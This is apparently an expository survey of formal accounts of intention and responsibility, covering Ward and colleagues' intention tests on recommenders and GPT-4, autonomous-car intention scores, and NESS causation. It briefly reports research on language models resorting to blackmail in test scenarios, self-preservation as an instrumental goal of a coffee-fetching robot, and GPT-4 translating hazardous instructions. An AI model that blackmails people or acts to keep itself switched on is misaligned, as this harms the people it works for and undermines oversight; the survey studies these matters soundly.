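The repair uses a "structural causal influence model", which adds decisions and utilities to a causal model. The modeller writes equations for everything except the decision, and the agent fills that gap with a policy, a rule that gives its decision for each thing it may observe. Once the policy is in place, the result is an ordinary causal model. The recommender needs four variables:

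- X is the viewer's state: wants comedy, wants drama, or asleep.
- D is the clip: comedy, drama, or an "addictive" clip that any awake viewer will watch.
- H is the viewing time: 8 hours if the viewer is asleep, 1 if the viewer is awake and the clip suits them or is addictive, and 0 otherwise.
- U is the system's utility, which equals H.

The system observes X before it chooses D. Its two equally good policies are to match the clip to the viewer and to show everyone the addictive clip.

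Ward and colleagues keep the basic idea that an intended outcome is one whose guarantee would remove the reason for acting. What they change is the guarantee. An ordinary intervention fixes a variable everywhere, whereas their "contextual" intervention fixes it only in chosen circumstances, meaning chosen values of the background variables, and leaves its equation alone in the rest. An agent following policy π intentionally causes the outcome of a variable O in circumstances e if O belongs to some set of variables Y, each with its own set of circumstances w (which for O must include e), and two conditions hold:

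- **Sufficiency.** For some alternative policy π̂ in the reference set, EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂, Y ← the values under π, in w only).
- **Minimality.** No smaller choice of variables or circumstances is sufficient.

Suppose 45% of viewers want comedy, 45% want drama and 10% are asleep. Matching clips to viewers yields an average of 0.45 + 0.45 + 0.8 = 1.7 hours. The alternative policy in the table always shows awake viewers the wrong kind of clip.

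| Viewers whose usual viewing time is guaranteed | Average hours under the wrong-clip policy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8 |
| Sleepers | 0.8 |
| Comedy fans | 1.25 |
| Comedy and drama fans | 1.7 |
| Everyone | 1.7 |

The smallest sufficient guarantee covers the comedy fans and the drama fans. The system therefore intentionally causes awake people to watch, but does not intentionally cause the sleepers' phones to play.

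An agent can also intend different outcomes in different circumstances. In another of their examples, a spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield, which may lie to the east or west. The spy intentionally causes the submarines to go east if the minefield is in the east and west if it is in the west. If a signal fails to arrive and the submarines enter the minefield by chance, the spy did not intentionally cause them to go there.

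The addictive policy gives the same numbers as the matching policy. So under the definition, both systems intend to make awake people watch, though one serves its viewers and the other gets them addicted. A modeller could separate the two by adding a variable for craving, which the addictive clip raises and which makes people watch. The system with the addictive policy would then intend the craving as a means. As in the looped-track case, the verdict depends on whether the model has a variable for the means.

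The result still depends on the reference set. If the set contains only the matching policy, the addictive policy does no better than it, and no guarantee is needed to make the two equal. The system then had no reason to prefer addiction to matching, and training may have settled on addiction by accident. The odd results about the student's job and the radio programme also remain, because they come from the second step of the earlier definition, which Ward and colleagues keep.

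### Causes, paths and instrumental goals

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. If the alternative policy would have led to the same outcome in some circumstances, guaranteeing the outcome there would add nothing, so minimality would remove those circumstances. An agent therefore cannot intentionally cause anything it believes it cannot influence, which excludes the sleepers.

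A drawback of this definition is that a marksman who is certain that nine other live bullets will hit the prisoner cannot intentionally cause the death, however much he wants it.

A second theorem is that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path in the diagram from the decision to something the agent values. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. The diagram has an arrow from his decision to the car but none from the car to his utility, so he did not intend to destroy it. If a diagram does have such a path, some choice of equations and probabilities makes the outcome intended, but others may not. An auditor with only the diagram could therefore rule out some intentions but not establish any. For a trained system, even drawing the arrows into the utility variable requires a view about what the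 system values.

The same condition on paths identifies what Tom Everitt and other researchers had earlier called an "instrumental control incentive". An agent has this incentive if it could gain or lose by controlling a variable separately from the other effects of its decision. Intention concerns why an agent chose its policy, while the incentive concerns what an agent with the best policy would gain or lose from such control. The shared condition connects intention to instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as means to something else and which have long worried AI safety researchers. A robot sent to fetch coffee needs beans and a working espresso machine, and it needs to stay switched on. If any of these were guaranteed, the robot could skip that part of its plan, so it intends all three.

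### Testing behaviour instead of beliefs

All of this assumes that we know what the agent believes and values. Nobody can confidently determine that by inspecting a trained network, so Ward and colleagues add a version of the definition that uses only behaviour. It tests for intention by guaranteeing the outcome in the real environment and checking whether the agent changes its policy.

They represent the agent as a function Γ, which gives the policy the agent would adopt in each altered version of the environment M. If its present policy is π = Γ(M), it "behaviourally intends" an outcome when there is a minimal set Y, with circumstances w, such that

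Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y ← the values under π, in w only)

The formula does not mention utility. Ward and colleagues prove that it agrees with the subjective definition if the agent meets two conditions. It must choose the best policy under every possible intervention, and it must keep its present policy over the alternative only when the present one is strictly better. The second condition is needed because, if viewing were guaranteed, the recommender would do equally well with any clips and might not change its policy. An observer would then miss the intention.

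The first condition is much harder to meet. After its developers stop training it, a recommender may keep applying the same rule in a changed world because it cannot detect the change. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4, the OpenAI language model they tested, comes close enough because it adapts to information in the prompt. They concede that it is unclear how far such models use a causal model in a robustly optimal way.

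Some later evidence is unfavourable. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked eight models to build towers from blocks whose heights they could measure only roughly. Most models estimated a block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task, but did much worse when it was one step in a larger one. Most fell short of what their abilities allowed, and encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. The theorem does not strictly apply to a system that leaves abilities unused. The models tested date from spring 2025 or earlier, and later ones may do better.

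### Coins, bananas and a doubtful translation

CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin, which is always at the far right in the standard version. Earlier researchers trained one agent on such levels and then put a coin directly in front of it, but the agent carried on to the end of the level. An agent trained with coins in many places went to the coin wherever it was.

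By the behavioural test, only the second agent intended to get the coin. Ward and colleagues note that the result for the first agent is incomplete, because one should also check whether the coin was part of a larger set of reasons. Putting a coin in an agent's path also does not quite guarantee that the agent gets it. The experiment still distinguishes two agents whose behaviour towards coins would look the same in ordinary play.

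Ward and colleagues made the "intervention" on GPT-4 by adding a sentence to the prompt. A user who thinks they are having a heart attack asks whether to chew an aspirin, and GPT-4 replies that they should call for emergency help and not treat themselves. When the user adds that an ambulance is on its way, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin, unless they are allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user to seek help.

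In a second demonstration, GPT-4 was told to make the user say "banana". When asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user mentioned a banana first, but kept going if the user mentioned an apple. The apple case makes this the better experiment, because it shows that not just any mention of fruit stops the hints. In a variant, GPT-4 was told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It steered the conversation towards monkeys and, once the user had said the word, moved on to bananas, as one would expect if "monkey" was an intended means.

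The result of the third demonstration is doubtful. A user asked GPT-4 to translate hazardous instructions from French, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make the substance, and named it, GPT-4 refused. Its behaviour changed when the user's knowledge was guaranteed, so by the test, GPT-4 had intended the user to have that knowledge.

On one reading, this verdict is wrong because the test used the wrong causal model. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the substance, much as Louis did not recognise the pedestrian as his uncle. On the other reading, GPT-4 knew all along but put helpfulness ahead of avoiding harm, and reversed that order once the user named the substance. Ward and colleagues say it may then have intended to instruct the user.

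The second reading supports the verdict less than it seems to, because if the added sentence changed GPT-4's priorities, the refusal does not show that the guarantee removed its reason for translating. On both readings, the sentence had an effect besides guaranteeing the outcome. A natural control would name the substance and say that the user does *not* know how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the naming would explain the change.

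*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) describes a test with controls of this kind. The experimenters change a fact that should decide the action, such as a reason or a veto, and check whether the model's choice from a fixed list changes in the expected direction. They also change irrelevant cues, which should not affect the choice. They fix the expected answers in advance, hide them from the model, and exclude its explanations from the main score.

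One could also intervene on the reasons a model writes down before it acts. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports experiments on scenarios in which models sometimes resort to blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation in the written reasoning had little causal effect on whether the models resorted to it, although a reader could easily have taken them for the motive. Sentences that researchers wrote or copied from elsewhere had small effects, and the models often ignored them, but some replacements that the model generated itself eliminated the blackmail altogether. A model might likewise ignore a guarantee typed into its prompt, so a lack of response is weak evidence that it did not intend the outcome.

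### Scoring a driver against the best and the worst

After a crash, investigators may have the car's software and a record of what happened. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose a way to examine them for evidence of intention. They model the situation as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of what comes next. For each state on the way to the crash, a program calculates three probabilities of a collision: the highest that any policy could produce (Pmax), the lowest (Pmin), and the one that the car's actual policy produces (P). Two scores follow:

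scope of agency = Pmax − Pmin

intention quotient = (P − Pmin)/(Pmax − Pmin)

If the worst possible driver would hit the pedestrian with probability 0.9, the best with 0.1 and the actual car with 0.7, the scope is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the quotient is (0.7 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.75. The score for a whole sequence of events is an average of the quotients that gives more weight to states with a larger scope. A state in which the car could make no difference gets no weight. For a video recommender, the same would be true of a state in which the viewer is asleep.

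In their case study, a car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road where a parked truck had blocked the view. The quotient was 0.73, but the scope was only 0.18, so there was little the car could have done. They had decided in advance that a scope of at least 0.5 would count as evidence of intention if the quotient was at least 0.75, and as evidence against it if the quotient was at most 0.25. Because the case met neither standard, they generated similar scenarios with a drier road, a clearer view or a more or less cautious pedestrian, and kept adding them until the averages met one of the standards or the total reached 100.

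Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, explains how the researchers had designed the three drivers they compared.

| Driver's design | Scenarios used | Intention quotient | Scope of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

The scores match the designs, and the result for the reckless driver was inconclusive. Cano Córdoba suggests that middling quotients may indicate recklessness or negligence, and that the thresholds could vary with the standard of proof, which is higher in criminal than in civil cases. He has not yet compared the scores with people's judgments of intention.

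This method makes it easier to compare drivers than Ward and colleagues' yes-or-no test does, but it loses the distinction between intended outcomes and side effects. When an agent pulls the lever on the ordinary side track, the scope is 1 because some policy would certainly kill the man and another would certainly spare him. The agent's policy kills him, so the quotient is also 1. This is the strongest evidence the method can give, and the looped track gives the same result. Adding scenarios would help to identify an agent who wanted the man dead, because one who only wanted to save the five would not pull the lever if the main track were empty. But it would not distinguish the side track from the loop, since an agent who only wants to save the five has no reason to pull the lever on either track when they are safe.

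The scores also do not account for beliefs. Cano Córdoba imagines a car whose camera misreads speed limits of 30 as 80. Its scores would be evidence that it intends to speed in slow zones, although it is trying to obey the signs. He replies that other road users face the same danger either way. That danger is a good reason to take the car off the road, but the manufacturer of a car with a faulty camera is surely less to blame than one that programmed its cars to speed.

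Everitt and colleagues measure goal-directedness on a similar scale with different end points. Theirs runs from random behaviour to the best a model could do given its own abilities, which they estimate by testing it on parts of the task. A clumsy system that does its best can therefore score 1. Cano Córdoba and colleagues compare an agent with the most effective policy anyone could follow, so a clumsy would-be killer could get a low intention quotient simply because he keeps missing.

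### Goals and the observer's model

In every method so far, an observer first chooses the variables, the possible goals and the alternatives. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. On their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

Rajcic and Søgaard mainly criticise a measure on which a mouse in a maze has the goal of reaching cheese to the extent that this goal predicts its movements. If there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good, and a wandering mouse behaves like one that is looking for cheese. If the cheese is replaced by a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, every route leads to the "goal". These cases are limited objections. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent cannot intend an outcome that it believes it will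 reach whatever it does, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measuring ability separately could deal with some of the cases.

The harder problem is how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, something yellow, or an end to its hunger, and all four goals would lead to the same run. Experiments can separate some of these goals, for instance by offering a different cheese or feeding the mouse first. The apple served the same purpose in the banana game. But a finite number of experiments will always leave some descriptions that fit equally well. The problem gets worse with other agents. If two mice compete, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

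*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) goes further and claims that whether a system is an agent at all depends on choices such as where to draw its boundary and which causal variables to use. Researchers who proposed a causal test for finding agents had already conceded that its results depend on the variables in the model.

Halpern's defence of causal models applies here to some extent. If two observers disagree about a system's goal, they can write down their models and look for an intervention on which the models' predictions differ. That may be enough for many safety decisions, and Rajcic and Søgaard say they are open to using these measures as practical tools if researchers state the assumptions and keep to suitable settings. They would rather watch agents in realistic simulations than try to detect goals. But a prosecutor who says that a system intended a death is claiming more than that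 attributing this intention to the system predicts its behaviour well.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside the system can settle the matter, because different internal mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to train classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. But this was a demanding test, because the classifiers had to find a signature common to separately trained networks, which is a different problem from looking for particular beliefs and plans in the activity of a single network.

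Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried that with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that moved through small grid mazes one step at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. By the behavioural test, opening the door was its reason for fetching the key in most runs, but something else apparently also led it to pick up the key. In another maze, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key 67% of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same maze without a key (71% against 76%).

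They then trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, as well as some of the agent's upcoming moves. The agent's actions were broadly consistent with this map. An observer can therefore judge a move by how the model apparently represented the maze, as the case of the misread speed limit requires.

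However, a probe can find information that the network does not use. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) makes this point and adds that outputs alone cannot show why an agent failed. To show that a decoded belief or plan was a reason for an action, researchers would have to change it inside the network and see whether the action changed too.

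## Two assassins and a death neither could prevent

Two snipers fire at the same victim, and both bullets go through the heart at the same instant. The victim would still have died if only one of them had fired, so neither shot is a but-for cause of the death. It would be absurd to conclude that nobody is responsible. Beckers uses the case to compare three definitions of responsibility: one from Braham and van Hees, one he builds from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's work, and his own. Each has a condition about causation and another about what the agent believed.

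| Definition | The act must be | The agent must have believed that some other act |
|---|---|---|
| Braham and van Hees | a direct "NESS" cause of the outcome | was less likely to cause the outcome |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, as reconstructed | a Halpern-Pearl cause, or part of one | made the outcome less likely |
| Beckers | a "counterfactual NESS" cause | made the outcome less likely, or made it equally likely with less chance of causing it |

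The reconstruction ignores the cost of the alternatives, which is important in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account. Beckers also simplifies Braham and van Hees. They hold an agent responsible only if he had a *reasonable* alternative, which excuses a driver who gives up his car at gunpoint to a man who uses it in a bank robbery. Beckers' definition lacks this condition, so it would make the driver responsible for the getaway. That would not by itself make the driver blameworthy, because Beckers treats responsibility as only a precondition of blame and leaves costs to a future theory of blame.

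### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test in the 1980s from earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome but would not have been sufficient without it. Braham and van Hees give the example of three walkers who lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger, when any two of them could have lifted it but one alone could not. Each walker's effort is a cause of the rescue because it is a necessary part of a sufficient pair, even though the other two could have managed without it.

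Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, translates the test into causal models. X = x directly NESS-causes Y = y if there is a set of other variables W, possibly empty, with actual values w, such that:

- X = x, W = w and Y = y all happened.
- X = x and W = w together guarantee Y = y, whatever values the remaining variables take.
- W = w alone does not guarantee it.

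For the snipers, let V be 1 if the victim dies, and let A1 and A2 be 1 if the first and second snipers fire, respectively. Then V = A1 ∨ A2. The first shot is a direct NESS cause because A1 = 1 guarantees the death whatever the second sniper does, while the empty set of conditions does not. The second shot is a direct NESS cause for the same reason. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, only the two shots together are a cause, and each shot is part of that cause. Both snipers can then be held responsible only if being part of a cause is enough for responsibility.

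Now suppose the first sniper is slightly faster. His bullet kills the victim, who collapses out of the way of the other bullet. Let H1 and H2 be 1 if the respective bullets hit. With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the equations are

V = H1 ∨ H2

H1 = A1

H2 = A2 ∧ ¬H1

The first shot is no longer a *direct* NESS cause of the death, because every set of actual conditions that guarantees the death contains H1 = 1, which guarantees it by itself. But the shot directly NESS-causes the hit, and the hit directly NESS-causes the death. Wright meant causation to run along such chains, and Beckers calls a chain of direct NESS causes simply a NESS cause. No chain leads from the slower shot to the death.

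Braham and van Hees's framework cannot represent this difference. They model the situation as a game in which a combination of strategies leads directly to an outcome. The bullets are not represented, so the framework treats the two snipers alike. Braham and van Hees acknowledge a related problem. One assassin can poison the victim in the morning, and another plans to shoot him in the afternoon, but only if the first has not poisoned him. The first does, so the second never fires. Yet the second assassin's strategy guarantees the death by itself, so it passes the NESS test. Braham and van Hees call this counterintuitive and suggest applying the test to the sequence of moves that the players actually made.

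Tracing NESS causes through chains creates another difficulty. Suppose the faster sniper does not fire, and the slower one kills the victim. Then A1 = 0 causes H1 = 0, which together with A2 = 1 guarantees H2 = 1, which guarantees the death. The faster sniper's failure to fire is therefore a NESS cause of the death. Beckers makes the problem worse by supposing that this sniper wrongly believed he was holding a flare gun, whose warning shot would have made the victim duck. He would then satisfy the belief condition too, and would be responsible for a death in which he had no part.

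Beckers addresses this by comparing paths. X = x is a counterfactual NESS cause of Y = y if it NESS-causes Y = y along some path of variables, and some other value of X would not have NESS-caused Y = y along any path made up only of variables from that one. When the fast sniper fires, the actual path runs through H1. If he had not fired, the path to the death would have run through H1 and H2. H2 is not on the actual path, so his shot is a cause. When he does not fire, the actual path runs through H1 and H2, and firing would have killed the victim through H1 alone. H1 is already on the actual path, so his restraint is not a cause.

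An earlier definition by Beckers and Joost Vennekens was stricter. It required that the alternative would not have NESS-caused the outcome by any route. This cleared a trainee assassin who shoots his victim while a supervisor waits to do it if he loses his nerve, because losing his nerve would also have led to the death. The new definition solves that problem by looking at paths, but it does not help with Bodyguard's antidote because it still uses only equations and values.

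### Who loads and who shoots

In the example of the prisoner that helped to sink the 2001 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots the prisoner:

D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C

The modified definition correctly does not count A's loading as a cause. But Beckers then changes the example so that C fires exactly when B does not (C = ¬B). Changing only A's act would not save the prisoner, because C would still fire, and neither would changing only B's, because B would fire a loaded gun. If both change, B pulls the trigger of an empty gun, C does not fire and the prisoner lives. A's loading is therefore part of a minimal cause, together with B's not shooting. On the NESS test and Beckers' version of it, A's loading is not a cause, because it could contribute only in combination with B's shooting, which never happened.

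A's loading and each sniper's shot are all only parts of causes under the Halpern-Pearl definition, so a defender of the definition can't clear A on this ground without also clearing both snipers.

A better reply is to improve the model. Let F be 1 if B's gun goes off, so that F = A ∧ B and D = F ∨ C. We can now hold F at its actual value of 0 and change only B's decision. C does not fire, B's gun does not go off, and the prisoner lives. B's not shooting is then a cause by itself, so the pair is no longer minimal and A's loading is no longer part of a cause.

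Adding F also changes a verdict under Beckers' definition. Without F, B's not shooting is not a counterfactual NESS cause of the death. Not shooting leads to the death through C, but shooting would have led to it directly, and a direct link counts as part of any longer path. With F in the model, the path from B's shooting runs through F, which is a new route, so B's not shooting becomes a cause. Beckers designed the definition to avoid such verdicts. His definition therefore also depends on the choice of variables, though not always in the same cases.

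Beckers takes a second counterexample from a review by Rosenberg and Glymour. A gang leader orders an obedient member to join him in a murder, and they shoot the victim together. If D is the leader's act, X the member's and Y the death, then X = D and Y = X ∨ D. The death depends on the leader alone, so under the modified definition he is the only cause, a result the reviewers call "morally intolerable". The member's shot is a cause under Beckers' definition.

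A finer model would help here too, because the variable D combines the leader's order with the leader's shot. If we give them separate variables and let both shots depend on the order, the two shots form a minimal cause and the member is part of it. Defenders of the definition can probably handle many counterexamples like this, but they first have to notice the wrong answer, and a machine that applies the definition to a ready-made model would not detect it. They could also give up the definition, since Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow others and name Wright's test as one.

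### The outcome or one's part in it

Braham and van Hees's condition for responsibility concerns whether an agent could avoid contributing to a harm, not whether he could make it less likely. Their draft defines an act's "avoidance potential" as the number of plausible combinations of other people's choices in which the act would not contribute to the outcome. A sniper who knows that his colleague is bound to fire cannot save the victim, but he can avoid being one of the killers, and they hold him responsible if he fires.

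Beckers gives an example in which the two aims conflict. A bomb has three detonators and two switches. The first detonator works if only switch 1 is on, the second if only switch 2 is on, and the third whenever switch 1 is on. The assassin at switch 2 thinks there is a 60% chance that his colleague will turn on switch 1.

| Switch 2 | Switch 1 | Probability | Explosion | Is the position of switch 2 a cause? |
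|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | 0.4 | Yes, by detonator 2 | Yes |
| On | On | 0.6 | Yes, by detonator 3 | No |
| Off | Off | 0.4 | No | No |
| Off | On | 0.6 | Yes, by detonators 1 and 3 | Yes |

Turning on switch 2 raises the chance of an explosion from 0.6 to 1. It also lowers the assassin's chance of *causing* an explosion from 0.6 to 0.4. He turns it on, his colleague does nothing, and the bomb goes off. He is not responsible under Braham and van Hees's condition, because he chose the act less likely to cause the explosion. That can't be right, since he made the explosion certain.

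The example depends on the bottom row, where leaving the switch off counts as a cause because it enables a detonator that merely duplicates another. Beckers shows that all three definitions of causation agree on this. But if it were not counted as a cause, the conflict would disappear, since leaving the switch off would then have no chance of causing anything.

Beckers concludes that the chance of the outcome comes first and the chance of causing it breaks ties. An agent who causes an outcome O by doing *a* is responsible for it if the agent believed that some alternative a′ met one of two conditions:

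- Pr(O if *a*) > Pr(O if a′).
- Pr(O if *a*) = Pr(O if a′), and *a* was more likely than a′ to cause O.

The tie-break is for cases like a firing squad of ten, where each member is sure that the other nine will fire and kill the prisoner. No one's shot changes the probability of death, so in Beckers' reconstruction of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner none of the ten is responsible. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees use the term "responsibility void" for a situation in which people's actions produce an outcome that no one is responsible for. Beckers finds this unacceptable, and under his definition all ten are responsible, because each could have stayed out of the killing without making the death any more likely.

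But under a strict ranking, a tiny difference in probability can change the verdict. Suppose one of the original snipers is certain that his colleague will fire and hit, but knows that his muzzle flash would give the victim a one-in-a-hundred chance to duck in time. Firing lowers the chance of death from 100% to 99%, so neither of Beckers' conditions holds. If he fires and both bullets strike the heart, he is not responsible by this definition, though he would be without the flash. A difference of one percentage point, which he may not have cared about, seems a poor reason to excuse him.

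### A degree without a ceiling

Beckers' degree of responsibility, which is unrelated to Chockler and Halpern's, adds the two probabilities together. Let a″ be the act that makes the outcome least likely or, if several acts tie, the one among them that is least likely to cause it. If the agent is responsible at all, then

degree = Pr(O if *a*) − Pr(O if a″) + α × max(0, Pr(*a* causes O) − Pr(a″ causes O))

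Here α is the weight given to causing the outcome relative to making it more likely. If the agent is not responsible, the degree of responsibility is 0.

| Agent | Increase in the chance of the outcome | Increase in the chance of causing it | Beckers' degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone assassin, certain to kill | 1 | 1 | 1 + α |
| Member of the firing squad | 0 | 1 | α |
| Assassin at switch 2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

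The lone assassin's score is above 1 for any positive α, so the degree is not a fraction of full responsibility. Dividing by 1 + α would put it on a scale from 0 to 1. Chockler and Halpern's degree shrinks as the squad grows, but a squad member's score here does not, so murderers could not reduce it below α by recruiting more accomplices.

How much this protects against dilution depends on α, a free parameter like N in the formula for blameworthiness. Beckers suggests no value for α. A squad member is half as responsible as the lone assassin if α is 1, and one-eleventh as responsible if α is 0.1.

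One could also drop the ranking and use the weighted sum to decide whether the agent is responsible, counting reductions as negative. The assassin at switch 2 would score 0.4 − 0.2α, which is positive for any α below 2. The sniper with the muzzle flash would score about −0.01 + 0.98α, which is positive unless α is tiny. Both would then be responsible, as they should be.

### Typical and atypical agents

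Beckers' degree for an agent depends on what he knows about other people's habits. Suppose one sniper fires on nine missions out of ten and the other on only one, and each knows this about the other. This time both fire, and either bullet is enough to kill. The reliable sniper expected to be the only one shooting, so by his own estimate his shot raised the chance of death by 0.9, and his degree is 0.9 + α. The hesitant sniper expected the victim to die anyway, so his degree is 0.1 + α. If it took two bullets to kill, the order would be reversed. The reliable sniper would have expected his shot to have no effect and would get 0.1 × (1 + α), while the hesitant one would get 0.9 × (1 + α).

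Beckers writes that recent experiments confirm this pattern and that his proposal explains both halves. He cites Kirfel and Lagnado's *Causal judgments about atypical actions are influenced by agents' epistemic states* (2021). But that study is framed around outcomes that need both agents, and its participants judged causation, not responsibility.

For such outcomes the evidence does support Beckers. Kirfel and Lagnado (2019), in *I know what you did last summer (and how often)*, showed people an office where using two coffee machines on a Friday cuts the power. Another version used microwaves. One colleague has used a machine all week, and the other does so for the first time on Friday. On a seven-point scale, 166 people agreed more strongly that the newcomer caused the power cut (5.52) than that the regular user did (4.54). They also thought the newcomer much more likely to have known that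 the other would use a machine. When the two colleagues worked in separate offices and had never met, causal ratings from 152 other people showed no reliable difference between them. What the agents could foresee therefore seems to matter more than how unusual their actions were, as Beckers's argument requires.

The 2021 study reports the same pattern. It also reports that people more readily infer a desire or intention from unusual behaviour when the agent could better foresee the result. Some of the effect on judgments may therefore come from assumed motives, which Beckers' formula leaves out.

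The evidence is much weaker when either agent alone is enough to cause the outcome. Kirfel and Lagnado (2018), in *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*, tested both kinds of outcome with a story about two drivers, Tom and Ben, whose parked cars stop a delivery truck from unloading on a Friday. In one version the truck needs one space, so only both cars together can block it. In the other it needs two spaces, so one car is enough. Tom has parked there all week, and Ben either has done the same or is parking there for the first time. Some participants read that a sign warned the drivers about the truck, and others read that there was no sign. The researchers analysed 453 people's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, of how far each driver caused the problem.

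When both cars were needed to block the truck and the drivers knew about it, people rated the newcomer Ben above Tom, 6.07 to 4.86. When the drivers did not know, there was no reliable difference. Both results fit Beckers' account. When one car was enough, people rated Tom slightly higher, 6.66 to 6.16, which is also the direction Beckers predicts. But his account predicts this gap only when the drivers know about the truck. Drivers who don't know a truck is coming do not expect to block it, so both should get a degree of 0. In fact, the gap was smaller when the drivers knew, only 0.36, and not statistically reliable.

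The explanation also requires that Tom and Ben knew each other's habits, which the experiment did not specify. Kirfel and Lagnado tentatively suggest another explanation, that someone who parks often will have seen the consequences before, but in the story the truck first appears on the last day.

People gave higher ratings overall when one car was enough (6.52) than when it took both (5.27). Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility are in the opposite order, since each driver gets 1/2 in the first case and 1 in the second. Beckers' formula could fit the result if α is large, because a driver whose car is enough by itself gets all of α, while one who needs the other car gets only part of it.

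In a second experiment, with 735 people, the truck came unpredictably, either once every nine days or once every four weeks, and the drivers' habits made no detectable difference. The formula predicts a much smaller gap in this case, because every probability in it is multiplied by the chance that the truck comes. But it also predicts that the degrees themselves will fall sharply, and they did not. Drivers who knew about the truck still got an average of 5.92 when one car was enough.

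All these figures are ratings of causation, which people may treat differently from responsibility. *The importance of epistemic intentions in ascription of responsibility* reports studies that asked about responsibility. People more often held agents responsible who knew that their action would have bad consequences, as all three definitions would suggest. But among agents who did not know, people more often held responsible those who could have found out, and they were more lenient towards agents who wanted to find out, even if those agents never did. Beckers formulates his definition in terms of the agent's own beliefs, so it gives someone who chose not to learn about a danger the same degree of responsibility as someone who had no way of knowing.

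## Frankfurt's Jones and philosophical accounts of responsibility

Jones wants Smith dead and poisons his drink. He does not know that Black, who also wants Smith dead, is watching him. If Jones had left the drink alone, Black would have given him a loaded gun and made him shoot Smith. Black never has to step in, because Jones acts for reasons of his own. Jones would have killed Smith whatever he decided, but hardly anyone would excuse him for that reason.

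Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner adapted this story from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), Frankfurt used such cases against the "principle of alternate possibilities", which holds that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. In his version, Black would have made Jones perform the same act if Jones had not chosen to do it himself. Frankfurt argued that Black's presence cannot reduce Jones's responsibility, because it did not influence what Jones did or why.

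According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), both sides in the debate about determinism usually took the principle for granted before Frankfurt. If nobody in a deterministic world can do otherwise, the principle implies that nobody in such a world is responsible for anything. Rejecting the principle removes that argument but doesn't prove that responsibility and determinism are compatible. *Responsibility and Control* (1982) points out that someone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility can still agree with Frankfurt that responsibility does not require control.

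Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blameworthiness by comparing an act with its alternatives, so their definition seems to have something like the principle of alternative possibilities built into it.

### Cause, intention and blame

Let JP be 1 if Jones poisons Smith, BP be 1 if Black persuades Jones to shoot, JS be 1 if Jones shoots, and SD be 1 if Smith dies:

BP = ¬JP

JS = BP

SD = JP ∨ JS

Jones poisons Smith, so JP = 1, BP = 0, JS = 0 and SD = 1. If we set JP to 0, Smith still dies, because Black then acts and Jones shoots. But if we also hold BP at its actual value of 0, nobody shoots and Smith lives. The poisoning is therefore an actual cause of the death, for the same reason that Suzy's throw is a cause of the bottle's shattering.

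Blameworthiness depends on what Jones believed. Let p be the probability, in his view, that Black would get him to shoot if he left the drink alone. Smith is then certain to die if Jones poisons him and has probability p of dying if he doesn't. If we ignore differences in cost, Jones's degree of blameworthiness for the death is

δ = 1 − p

A Jones who has never heard of Black has p = 0 and a degree of 1, so the definition gives the same result as Frankfurt in the ordinary case. A Jones who gives Black a 60% chance of success has a degree of 0.4. If Jones is certain that Black would succeed, his degree is 0.

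Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this result and add that Jones intends to kill Smith even if he is certain that Smith will die anyway. That does not quite follow from their definition of intention. Suppose Smith's death is worth 10 to Jones, who cares about nothing else. Poisoning the drink and leaving it alone are then both worth 10, because Smith dies either way. Jones has no reason to prefer poisoning him, so under the definition he intends no outcome.

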